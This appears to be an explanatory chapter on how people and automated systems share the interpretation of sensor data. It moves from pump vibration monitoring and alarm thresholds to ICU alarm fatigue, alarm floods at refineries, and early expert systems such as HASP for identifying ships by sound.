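# People and automation in interpreting large streams of sensor data

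## From sensor readings to decisions

Sensor interpretation means turning readings from measuring instruments into conclusions about the world, and usually into action. A seismologist does it when judging whether a signal on several seismometers was an earthquake. So does a nurse when a heart monitor sounds, or a sonar operator when a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up a hum. Each works from a sensor stream, which is a continuous flow of readings from one or more devices. These streams have long produced more readings than the available people can review, and machines now do part of the work nearly everywhere and all of it in some places. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, traces the question of how to divide the work to the 1950s, when Paul Fitts proposed a protocol for dividing tasks between people and machines in air traffic control.

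In this section, an event is something that happens in the world, such as an earthquake or a pump failure. A detection is a judgement, by a person or a machine, that something in the stream differs from the background. One event can cause many detections, and many detections are not caused by any event.

### One pump, four steps

A vibration sensor on a pump is a good first case because the physics is simple and outages can be expensive. A single outage can cost millions of dollars in lost production, according to *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025). A healthy pump vibrates in a steady pattern, and most faults change that pattern before they stop the pump.

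The international standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (ISO, 2007) describes six blocks of processing that turn readings into advice, and leaves the action to someone or something else. Four steps are enough here: collecting and filtering the readings, detecting a change, interpreting its cause, and deciding what to do and doing it.

Collecting the readings already involves choices. Vasilache, Nitzsche and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance*, bolted a commercial wireless sensor to an industrial pump of the kind that moves thick liquids with a turning screw. The sensor took 6,664 readings a second along each of three axes, which is about 20,000 numbers a second, or 1.7 billion a day if it ran without pause. But it recorded for only about two and a half seconds at a time and then needed 13 seconds to send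 the result over Bluetooth, so it missed more than four fifths of the pump's running time. Many plants still send a technician round to take readings with a portable instrument. The Hydraulic Institute's *Pump Vibration & Troubleshooting Strategies, Part 2* (2023) advises measuring at the same points and under the same operating conditions each time, because otherwise the trend means little.

Filtering removes useless or false data. ISO asks that the early blocks mark their output as good, bad or undetermined, and it lists calibration, background noise, rounding and human input among the sources of error. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) notes that researchers have focused mostly on improving diagnosis and have studied the screening of erroneous signals far less systematically.

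Detecting a change means comparing the pump's current readings with its past readings or with a limit. The usual summary is the root mean square of the vibration velocity, which is the square root of the average of the squared velocity readings.

$$v_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2}$$

When engineers commission a pump, they record its baseline vibration level, and a machine can then raise an alarm whenever the level passes a set value. Because the level combines all frequencies into one number, it can show that something has changed but gives little indication of what. An operator who walks past and notices that the pump sounds rough has also detected a change.

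To interpret the vibration, the analyst (or the analyst's software) breaks it into its component frequencies and compares them with the speed of the shaft. According to the Hydraulic Institute, a strong peak at once per turn may indicate an unbalanced rotor, and a peak at the rate at which the impeller's vanes go by may indicate the vanes passing the tip of the casing. Neither peak is conclusive. Misalignment and imbalance, for example, can produce similar frequencies, so the analyst also compares the timing of the movement at two points. When the movement is measured along the shaft, the two points move out of phase if the shaft is bent and in phase if the imbalance is at the overhanging end. This is a small example of sense-making, which means working out what detections mean by fitting them to an explanation and revising the explanation as data arrive.

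Machines can do this step as well. Vasilache and colleagues trained a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to sort the vibration of their pump into normal running, overpressure and cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing in the liquid). It was right more than 97 percent of the time and missed no case of either fault. The test and training recordings came from the same pump and the same roughly 170 minutes of data, so the result gives little indication of how the network would do on a different pump. The network also depended on human judgment, because an experienced operator listened to the pump with a stethoscope to correct the cavitation labels, which the researchers had first assigned by suction pressure.

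Sensor readings can show where a fault is without showing its cause. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Predictive Maintenance Technologies* describes a facility where pump bearings kept failing. An infrared camera confirmed that the lower bearing ran hot. The pump and motor were designed to lie horizontally, but someone had mounted the pump vertically beneath the motor to save floor space, which put a load on the lower bearing that it wasn't built to carry.

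Finally, the operator decides whether to stop the pump at once, slow it down, order a part and wait for the next planned stop, or leave it alone. The right choice depends on how fast the fault is growing, whether there is a spare pump, and what the plant has to deliver that week.

In working plants, people and machines commonly share these steps. For *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier. Sensors send recordings to a database, and software checks them against rules that analysts have written for each component. If a recording triggers a rule, an analyst looks at the signal and, if the fault is serious, writes a work order. The software detects faults and makes a first classification,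 but judging severity, estimating how long the part will last and choosing the repair still depend largely on people.

### Interpreting and deciding

It is easy to run the third and fourth steps together, since a confident diagnosis often seems to carry its own instruction. They are different jobs. Suppose that stopping the pump for inspection costs $10,000, that a breakdown costs $200,000, and that an inspection always prevents the breakdown. Stopping then pays whenever the probability of a breakdown, p, satisfies

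$$p \times 200{,}000 > 10{,}000,$$

that is, whenever p is above 5 percent. Now give the plant a standby pump, so that a breakdown costs only $20,000. The break-even point rises to 50 percent. At a 20 percent chance of breakdown the first plant should stop its pump and the second should keep running, although both have the same readings and the same interpretation of them.

A machine that reports a 20 percent chance of breakdown is interpreting data, while one that cuts the power is carrying out a decision that an engineer made earlier by choosing the limit. Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, make a similar distinction in their guidance for industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They treat passive systems, which make recommendations, differently from active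 ones, which directly influence control. Staff can put a recommendation through the plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes. Active systems call for more caution, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it.

Decision support, which is software that only organises evidence or gives advice, can end up making the decisions in practice without anyone having chosen this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, even if a person formally signs it off.

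### Three ways to run the pump

Engineers and regulators usually describe the division of authority by where the person stands in relation to a "loop" of measuring and adjusting.

With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person decides or approves. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017) describes such machines as working for a period and then stopping to wait for a human. The pump's monitoring system might report probable cavitation and suggest a lower speed, but the pump would stay at its old speed, probably still cavitating, until an operator agreed, which could take longer if the operator was at the other end of the plant. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, recommend close human involvement where conditions are complex or uncertain and machines perform poorly, but warn that asking for human input at every step creates bottlenecks.

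With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person watches and can stop it. The controller would slow the pump by itself and show the change on a screen, and the operator could overrule it. One person can look after many pumps this way. But the operator has to know enough about each pump's state to tell a good intervention from a bad one, and has to trust the controller about as much as its reliability warrants. Methnani and colleagues note that supervisors who trust a system too much rarely step in, and those who trust it too little step in too often.

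A fully automatic system acts before a person can intervene. Large rotating machines commonly have such a protection system, built to Standard 670 of the American Petroleum Institute. Meggitt's *General API 670 requirements for machinery protection systems* describes two levels of alarm, "alert" and "danger". The "danger" alarm commonly operates a relay that starts a safe shutdown, or "trip". Emerson's *Rotating Machinery Protection and API Standard 670* notes that owners can choose to apply the standard to pumps. The standard typically calls for a reaction time of 100 milliseconds. To avoid shutting down over a stray spike, the system usually waits until the vibration has stayed above the limit for one to three seconds, according to the engineering site Vibrationdata, but that would barely give an operator time to read the message.

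A single pump can run under more than one of these arrangements at once. The alert level gives people time to plan a repair, so a human is in the loop; at the danger level the trip is automatic. The labels also fit single steps better than whole systems. The Swedish analysts are in the loop for every repair, but they normally see only the recordings that a rule has flagged. When no rule fires, the machine has in practice decided that there is nothing to look at. (Researchers have built finer scales of automation; Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), for instance, distinguish four kinds of function that a designer can automate to different degrees.)

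### From one sensor to thousands

An attentive engineer could look after one pump with one sensor by hand. A network of sensors is harder to manage, and the larger number of readings is only part of the reason.

The obvious difficulty is the volume of data. Löwenmark and colleagues worked with the records of a single paper machine. Its database backup was 150 gigabytes, and almost none of the data had been annotated by a person. They say there are far too many stored recordings for a person to analyse each one, so the plants rely on rules to pick out the ones worth seeing.

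Sensor readings also contain noise, meaning here any variation unrelated to a new fault. In an example from the Hydraulic Institute, a pump running near top speed vibrated almost twice as strongly at 71 percent of its most efficient flow as at 93 percent. A vibration limit that suits the higher flow will raise alarms at the lower one. An engineer who knows the pump can allow for this, but someone has to supply the same knowledge for every machine in the network.

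Sensors also break. If each one fails on average once in ten years, a plant with a thousand of them will see about two failures a week. The signal from a loose cable can also look like that of a damaged bearing. Löwenmark and colleagues asked analysts what they wanted from better systems, and the top request was fewer false alarms, particularly those from cable and sensor faults. They report that the analysts consider fewer than 20 percent of alarms informative.

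The last difficulty arises only with multiple sensors, because one event can show up on many of them. A failing bearing shakes its own housing, the motor, the pipework and perhaps the pump next door, so six alarms may mean one fault or two. An earthquake reaches each seismometer at a different time, and a person or program has to work out which detections belong together before locating it. Grouping detections wrongly can produce a false event or hide a real one inside another. Overlapping readings are also useful. The analyst told a bent shaft from an imbalance by comparing two measuring points, and protection systems use voting between channels so that one bad sensor need not stop the machine.

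### The arguments about keeping a person

People who want a human to keep making the decision give five main reasons. Four are claims about performance, which experiments can test, and the fifth is a different kind of reason.

The first reason is that trained people interpret difficult signals more accurately than machines do, so plants still leave the severity of a fault to an expert. People also know the context, including facts that no sensor measures, such as that a pump was mounted upside down. They can cope with situations that the designers did not foresee, although the European Data Protection Supervisor says they need enough time and a usable interface. They also catch the machine's errors. CISA and its partner agencies make this case for plants, and add that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for an emergency. The remaining reason is responsibility. The agencies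 write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." If a decision does harm, someone has to answer for it, and Methnani and colleagues argue that it must be possible to trace the decision to a person who knew of that responsibility and accepted it.

The arguments for automation are more practical. There is too much data for people to read, and some decisions have to come faster than a person can react. People also get tired and bored. Steve Hilton, an industry analyst who wrote a column on automatic control from sensor data, pointed out that they are especially prone to error in repetitive work, which machines can repeat almost without limit. Two analysts may read the same trace differently, and one analyst may read it differently from day to day. Relying on people is also expensive, because a plant has to pay wages for round-the-clock cover and loses money while it waits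 for an answer. Hilton suspected that much of the resistance to automation had little to do with performance. He thought people overrate their own judgement, feel doubly at fault when a machine they trusted goes wrong, and worry, with some reason, about their jobs.

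## Alarms, rare events and false alarms

Detecting a change is often the first step that people hand over to a machine, and the simplest way to automate it is a threshold, like the vibration limit on the pump. A threshold replaces a long list of numbers with a short list of moments when someone ought to look. The short list's usefulness depends on where the engineer sets the limit and on how often real faults happen, which the engineer usually can't choose.

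### Setting the threshold

Readings from healthy and faulty machines both vary, and the two ranges usually overlap. With any alarm limit set within the overlap, some faulty machines stay below it and some healthy ones go above it. Lowering the limit catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, an engineer has to reduce the overlap, for example by using a better sensor or measuring something that responds more strongly to the fault.

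Two numbers describe how an alarm performs at a given limit. Its sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which it sounds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the limit changes. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that every such curve has the same two ends. An alarm that never sounds has no false alarms but detects nothing, while one that always sounds detects every event but is useless because it also sounds when there is no event. He adds that a very low limit catches all the real events along with other things that resemble them.

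*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that designers tend to set alarm thresholds low because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that makers of patient monitors do this on purpose. Low thresholds can be sensible for any single alarm, but they work less well when events are rare and the same few people have to answer all the alarms.

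### How many alarms are real

Someone who answers an alarm mainly wants to know how likely it is to be real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real. It depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases examined. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

The top of the fraction stands for the true alarms, and the bottom for the true and false alarms together.

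Suppose that a company reads 10,000 sensors once a minute, which makes 14.4 million readings a day. Ten of those readings come from real faults. The alarm detects 90 percent of them, and one healthy reading in 100,000 also sets it off. There will be 9 true alarms a day and about 144 false ones, so

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{9}{9 + 144} \approx 0.06$$

Only about 6 percent of the alarms, or one in 17, are real. There are more than a million healthy readings for every faulty one, so even one error per 100,000 healthy readings produces far more false alarms than real ones. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since catching all ten faults would raise the share of real alarms to only 6.5 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.6 million healthy readings.

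The table shows what happens when the engineer moves the limit, assuming that healthy and faulty readings follow bell curves of equal width with peaks about 5.5 standard deviations apart. These assumptions reproduce the figures in the example.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Faults detected per day (of 10) | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 9.7 | 1,440 | 0.7% |
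| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 144 | 6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 79% | 7.9 | 14 | 35% |
| 1 in 10 million | 64% | 6.4 | 1.4 | 82% |

At the strictest setting an operator could believe most alarms, but the system would miss more than a third of the faults.

Process plants commonly take their alarm targets from *Alarm Systems* (2024), known to engineers as EEMUA 191, a guide from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to ABB, a maker of control systems, the guide recommends a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes during steady operation. For an operator's post staffed around the clock, that comes to 144 a day, so the 153 in the example is only slightly over the limit. The target restricts only how often alarms interrupt an operator, so a plant can come close to meeting it even when 16 of every 17 alarms are false.

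The calculation also depends on what counts as a case. If the company read the same sensors once a second and kept the same false-alarm rate per reading, it would have 60 times as many false alarms for the same number of faults. Most faults last longer than one reading, so the engineer could require two high readings in a row before an alarm. If false readings were independent of each other, this would cut the false alarms from 144 a day to about one in two years. But they usually aren't independent. A loose cable can produce one high reading after another, which may be why the Swedish analysts whom Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed complained so much about cable and sensor faults.

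### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

Axelsson studied software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers, which would write about a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million would be evidence of an intrusion. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66 percent of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70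 percent, 58 percent would be real. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson writes that by then no one will care when the alarm goes off.

He then compared these requirements with published tests. Signature detectors look for known attack patterns, and the best of them came close to meeting his requirements. Anomaly detectors flag anything unusual, so they might catch new kinds of attack, but the ones he had results for raised at least ten times too many false alarms. Several of the systems he reviewed were 10 to 1,000 times over his limit. These results are more than 25 years old and don't describe current products. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. Keeping false alarms low enough is hardest for detectors of faults that nobody has described in advance,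 because much harmless activity is also unusual.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an educated guess and that his rates depended on his choice of ten log records as the unit of analysis. He also acknowledged that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. Erbacher and colleagues later revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and proposed that researchers analyse false alarms as thoroughly as true ones.

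### Counting alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have some of the best data on real alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units (77 beds) in San Francisco during March 2013. They included all 461 patients and also stored the underlying heart, blood pressure, oxygen and breathing signals.

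The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a single bed produced more alarms than EEMUA recommends for an operator running a plant.

Four nurses with doctorates and training in reading heart traces judged whether 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all warning of a dangerous heart rhythm, were real. They could look at all seven heart traces, as well as the blood pressure and oxygen signals and the patient's records where those helped. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent. The nurses judged 88.8 percent of all the alarms to be false. The share ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat.

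One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 percent, but that patient alone doesn't explain the high rate of false alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms would still have been false. A more important limit is that the nurses judged only alarms that had sounded, so the study measured the positive predictive value, about 11 percent, but not how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

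Bad signals were not the main cause. Only about 9 percent of the false alarms came with a poor heart trace. Much more often the monitor's software had failed to use a good trace that was available. When monitors reported that a heart had stopped and it hadn't, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven traces in 91 percent of cases. Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat of around 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard limit was 130. The monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. (Programs that classify heart rhythms with neural networks come up in "Neural networks that read sensor data".)

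An alarm can also be true without calling for action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. A ten-second delay before the alarm would have removed 85 percent of the 168. A 30-second delay would have removed more, but it would have alerted staff half a minute later to the 12 long episodes, all of which were life-threatening.

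Later publications mostly give similar figures. The systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that 85 to 99 percent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that intensive care nurses spend 35 percent of their working time responding to alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites a false alarm share of 86 to 99.5 percent. Comparing these numbers closely is risky because "clinically insignificant" can include true alarms, like the short episodes of tachycardia.

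The effect on nurses is less certain. "Alarm fatigue" means that frequent alarms desensitise staff, who then respond late or not at all. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. US health officials attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers lack evidence on how closely fatigue tracks the number of alarms, and don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

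*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, and it relied on nurses' own reports of fatigue without timing their responses. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a more recent review, points out that alarms from several patients can sound at once and the nurse has to choose between them, which alarm counts per bed don't show.

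### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. In laboratory experiments, false alarms mainly weaken compliance. People respond more slowly or stop responding, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Missed events weaken reliance, but only once people find out about them. Until then, people wrongly assume that all is well.

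Such a miss is hard to discover when faults are rare. In the example of the 10,000 sensors, a reading that triggers no alarm has about a one in 14 million chance of being a missed fault. An operator could assume for months that no alarm means no fault and hardly ever be wrong, but would notice the false alarms on the first day. This is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, without checking other evidence ("What happens to people who supervise automated systems" covers it in detail).

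Wickens and Colcombe tested how misses and false alarms affect student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small display for conflicts (aircraft that would come too close). An automatic alert helped them but was right only 75 percent of the time. In one experiment it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less often, but they kept the cursor on target better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

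That conclusion may not carry over to a plant or a hospital, because more than half of the aircraft in the experiment really were on a conflicting course. Even the version with many false alarms was right 42 of the 58 times it sounded, or 72 percent. The pilots therefore had good reason to keep paying attention to it, much more than an operator has with an alarm that is right 6 percent of the time.

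The speed at which alarms arrive also matters. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton asked people to pick out important alarms from a longer series. The important ones made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the total, and alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people did, but the proportion did not. This suggests that people can search a list of mostly irrelevant alarms if they have time and are trying to, though it gives little indication of whether they would keep trying after a month of night shifts.

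### The alarm and the person as two detectors

An alarm that a person checks is really two detectors in series. The machine examines every reading and passes on those above its limit, and the person examines what the machine has passed on. If they make their errors independently, the sensitivity of the pair is the product of the two sensitivities, and the same goes for the false-alarm rates:

$$s_{\text{pair}} = s_{\text{machine}} \times s_{\text{person}}, \qquad f_{\text{pair}} = f_{\text{machine}} \times f_{\text{person}}$$

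The person can therefore remove false alarms but can't recover a fault that the machine failed to flag. With the crews of airliners and power-station control rooms in mind, Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. They showed that the threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and person together.

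The sensor example shows why, using the previous section's pump costs of $10,000 for a stop and $200,000 for a breakdown. If the machine stops the equipment at every alarm, the cheapest of the four settings in the table is one false alarm per million readings. At the two lower thresholds, the extra stops cost more than the breakdowns they prevent. If a person checks each alarm first, at $200 a time, and always judges correctly, false alarms cost much less and the best setting becomes one in 100,000. The person and machine together then catch nine faults a day, compared with about eight for the machine alone.

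But the person's time is limited. Suppose they can check only ten alarms a day, picked at random. At one in 100,000, there are 153 alarms a day, and on more than half of all days the person will find no real fault. At one in 10 million, there are about eight alarms a day, so the person can check them all and find more than six faults. The best threshold for the person and machine together is now stricter than the best for the machine alone.

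The person's sensitivity also changes with the threshold. An operator who knows that only one alarm in 17 is real is right to demand strong evidence before stopping a machine, but will sometimes dismiss a real fault as a result. This follows from the same arithmetic as the positive predictive value, though it can look like carelessness. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis shows that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

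In practice the two detectors often don't fail independently, because they use the same data. Drew and colleagues found cases in which movement, such as a patient brushing their teeth, distorted six of the seven heart traces and left one clean. The bedside screen showed only two traces, and often the clean one wasn't among them. A nurse who checked the alarm against the screen would probably have confirmed it. To catch that kind of error, the person needs evidence the machine didn't use, which they might get by looking at the patient.

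Sorkin thought that people turn alarms off because designers set the threshold so low that most alarms are false, according to Acoustics Today's *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019). He proposed an alarm with several levels to show how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a simulated version and found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. The evidence since then is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from three levels over two. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when flying was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

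### Alarm floods

Alarms that average one every ten minutes can still arrive in short bursts separated by long quiet periods. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Many alarms in a flood may be true, since one failure can set off alarms on all the equipment around it.

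The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A thunderstorm upset the plant in the morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to bring it back under control. A valve that the control system showed as open was shut, so liquid built up in the plant and eventually reached a pipe in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

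Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every two and a half seconds, about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. HSE's short summary of the official report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms among the things that made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave no overview of the process. The operators needed to compare flows into and out of the equipment to work out that the valve was shut, and the alarms left them little time to do it.

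Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A better alarm system alone might not have prevented the explosion.

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from a group that works on human performance in the oil and gas industry, describes another plant with the same problem as Milford Haven. Operators at the gas plant at Longford, Australia, dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day and, during one incident, 8,500. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* explains that plants get into this state gradually, as companies add an alarm for each possible failure they discover, until the number of alarms itself starts to cause failures. Lloyd's Register (2024), which interviewed ships' crews and analysed their alarm data, found a similar problem at sea, where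 many separate requirements for alarms have unintended consequences when they are combined on one ship.

### Grouping, suppressing and prioritising alarms

The first step in alarm management is to decide whether each alarm should exist. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. An alarm that calls for no response only distracts them. The San Francisco hospital applied a similar test when it silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a mild disturbance that needs no treatment. Drew and colleagues expected this one change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

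Such reviews can help, but a modest clean-up may leave a plant far from the target. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, where nine alarms made up 85 percent of the activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. After a review, the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 percent, and the average rate fell by 26 percent, to about seven alarms every ten minutes. Most of the activity from the nine worst alarms must have survived the review, since all the others had made up only 15 percent of the original total. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns that meeting the EEMUA targets may mean cutting alarms about tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this without making operators less aware of what the plant is doing.

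Grouping combines related alarms into one message. If a pump stops, the operator sees "pump stopped" and can open the message to find the low flow, low pressure and rising tank level that followed. This works well against alarm floods, where one event causes many detections. It can also go wrong in the way described in the previous section. If a second fault causes low pressure at the same moment, the software may group that alarm with those from the first.

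Suppression holds back alarms that a designer expects to be irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off for repair. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a time. The silence can outlast the reason for it, so Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* advises companies to make sure that suppressed alarms come back when they are relevant again. The monitors in San Francisco had a more worrying kind of suppression built in. When a heart trace stayed noisy for long enough, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms, including fatal ones. It sounded an alarm to report this, but staff had to notice that alarm among all the others.

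Prioritising ranks alarms without reducing their number, so that the operator can deal with the most urgent first. ABB gives the recommended split as 5 percent high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. If most alarms are high priority, operators can't use the ranking to decide which to deal with first. But a low rank can hide an early sign of something serious. The most common alarm in the San Francisco study, with 854,901 instances, was for extra heartbeats. Doctors stopped treating these routinely after a 1989 trial found that patients given drugs to suppress them died more often than patients given a placebo, so the hospital shows the alarm only as a silent message. In a patient who has started on certain drugs, however, extra beats can be a warning sign of a potentially fatal rhythm. Drew and colleagues propose an alarm that would sound only when extra beats occur together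 with a lengthening of the interval in the heart trace that those drugs affect.

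## Expert systems that read sensor data

The alarm that Drew and colleagues proposed for patients on certain drugs is in effect a rule with two conditions. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from many such rules, which its developers write based on what human specialists know. Engineers began building expert systems for sensor data in the 1970s because they wanted programs that could interpret a signal as well as detect it.

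### Identifying ships by their sound

In 1972 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), asked researchers at Stanford University and the company Systems Control Technology to study whether a program could identify ships from underwater sound. The agency wanted to monitor a large area of ocean, and the usual statistical methods seemed to need too much computing for that. The team worked on a program called HASP until 1975 and on its successor, SIAP, from 1976 to early 1980. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Anton and colleagues, 1982) describes both programs.

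Arrays of hydrophones at the edge of an ocean region picked up the sound. Each array detected the rough direction a sound came from and produced a separate channel of data for each direction. A ship's shafts, propellers and engines give off steady tones, along with other tones at multiples of those frequencies. On a sonogram, a chart of frequency against time, each steady tone appears as a vertical line. Sonar analysts learn to recognise classes of ship by their patterns of lines.

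If a channel contains only one ship, the analyst mainly has to compare its pattern with stored ones. The job is much harder when several ships share a channel, or when the sound of one ship spreads over several channels. Analysts then have to work out which lines belong to which ship, and they start identifying the ships before they finish. A guess about what kind of ship is present helps them sort the lines, which they then use to check the guess. Nii and her colleagues wanted a program that worked the same way.

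### From line segments to vessels

HASP described the ocean at five levels. Each entry at one level combined entries from the level below.

| Level | What an entry stands for |
|---|---|
| Line segment | A stretch of one tone, from a five-minute summary of a channel |
| Line | Segments that continue the same tone over time |
| Harmonic set | Lines at multiples of one basic frequency |
| Source | The propeller, shaft or engine that makes the sound |
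| Vessel | The ship that carries the sources, with its class, position, speed and course |

HASP started from people's descriptions of the hydrophone data and never received the signals themselves. People picked out the line segments in the data and described features such as their strength, steadiness and duration. The purpose of SIAP was to automate this step.

IF-THEN rules connected the levels. Under one rule, if a new segment resembled an earlier line whose source had gone silent within the past 30 minutes, the program attached the segment to that line and recorded, with a confidence of 0.5, that the source had come back. Under another, if harmonic sets on two channels matched, the program attributed them to the same source with a confidence of 0.6. Other rules adjusted earlier conclusions. For example, if a source belonged to a ship of class "Cherry" or "Iris" and its tones had been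 stable for a while, the program raised its confidence in both classes by 0.3.

Human experts estimated these weights, which Nii and colleagues call an informal measure of confidence. They aren't probabilities, as the weights for one ship's possible classes in the example below add up to more than 26. They can rank the candidates, but a candidate with a weight of 8 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one with a weight of 4.

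Most signal-processing programs of the time worked in one direction, from signal to segments to identification. Errors build up in such a chain. If each of the four steps from segment to vessel is right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result, then the program identifies only about four ships in five correctly:

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

HASP reduced this problem by letting information flow in both directions. All the rules read from and wrote to one shared description of the ocean, which the team called the "current best hypothesis". It did the same job as the situation board analysts used to track ships, and also recorded which rule had produced each conclusion. The team took this design from HEARSAY-II, a speech-recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University. They had first considered listing every possible explanation and eliminating the ones that didn't fit,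 as an earlier Stanford program did for chemical structures, but spent much of the first year establishing that this wouldn't work for the ocean.

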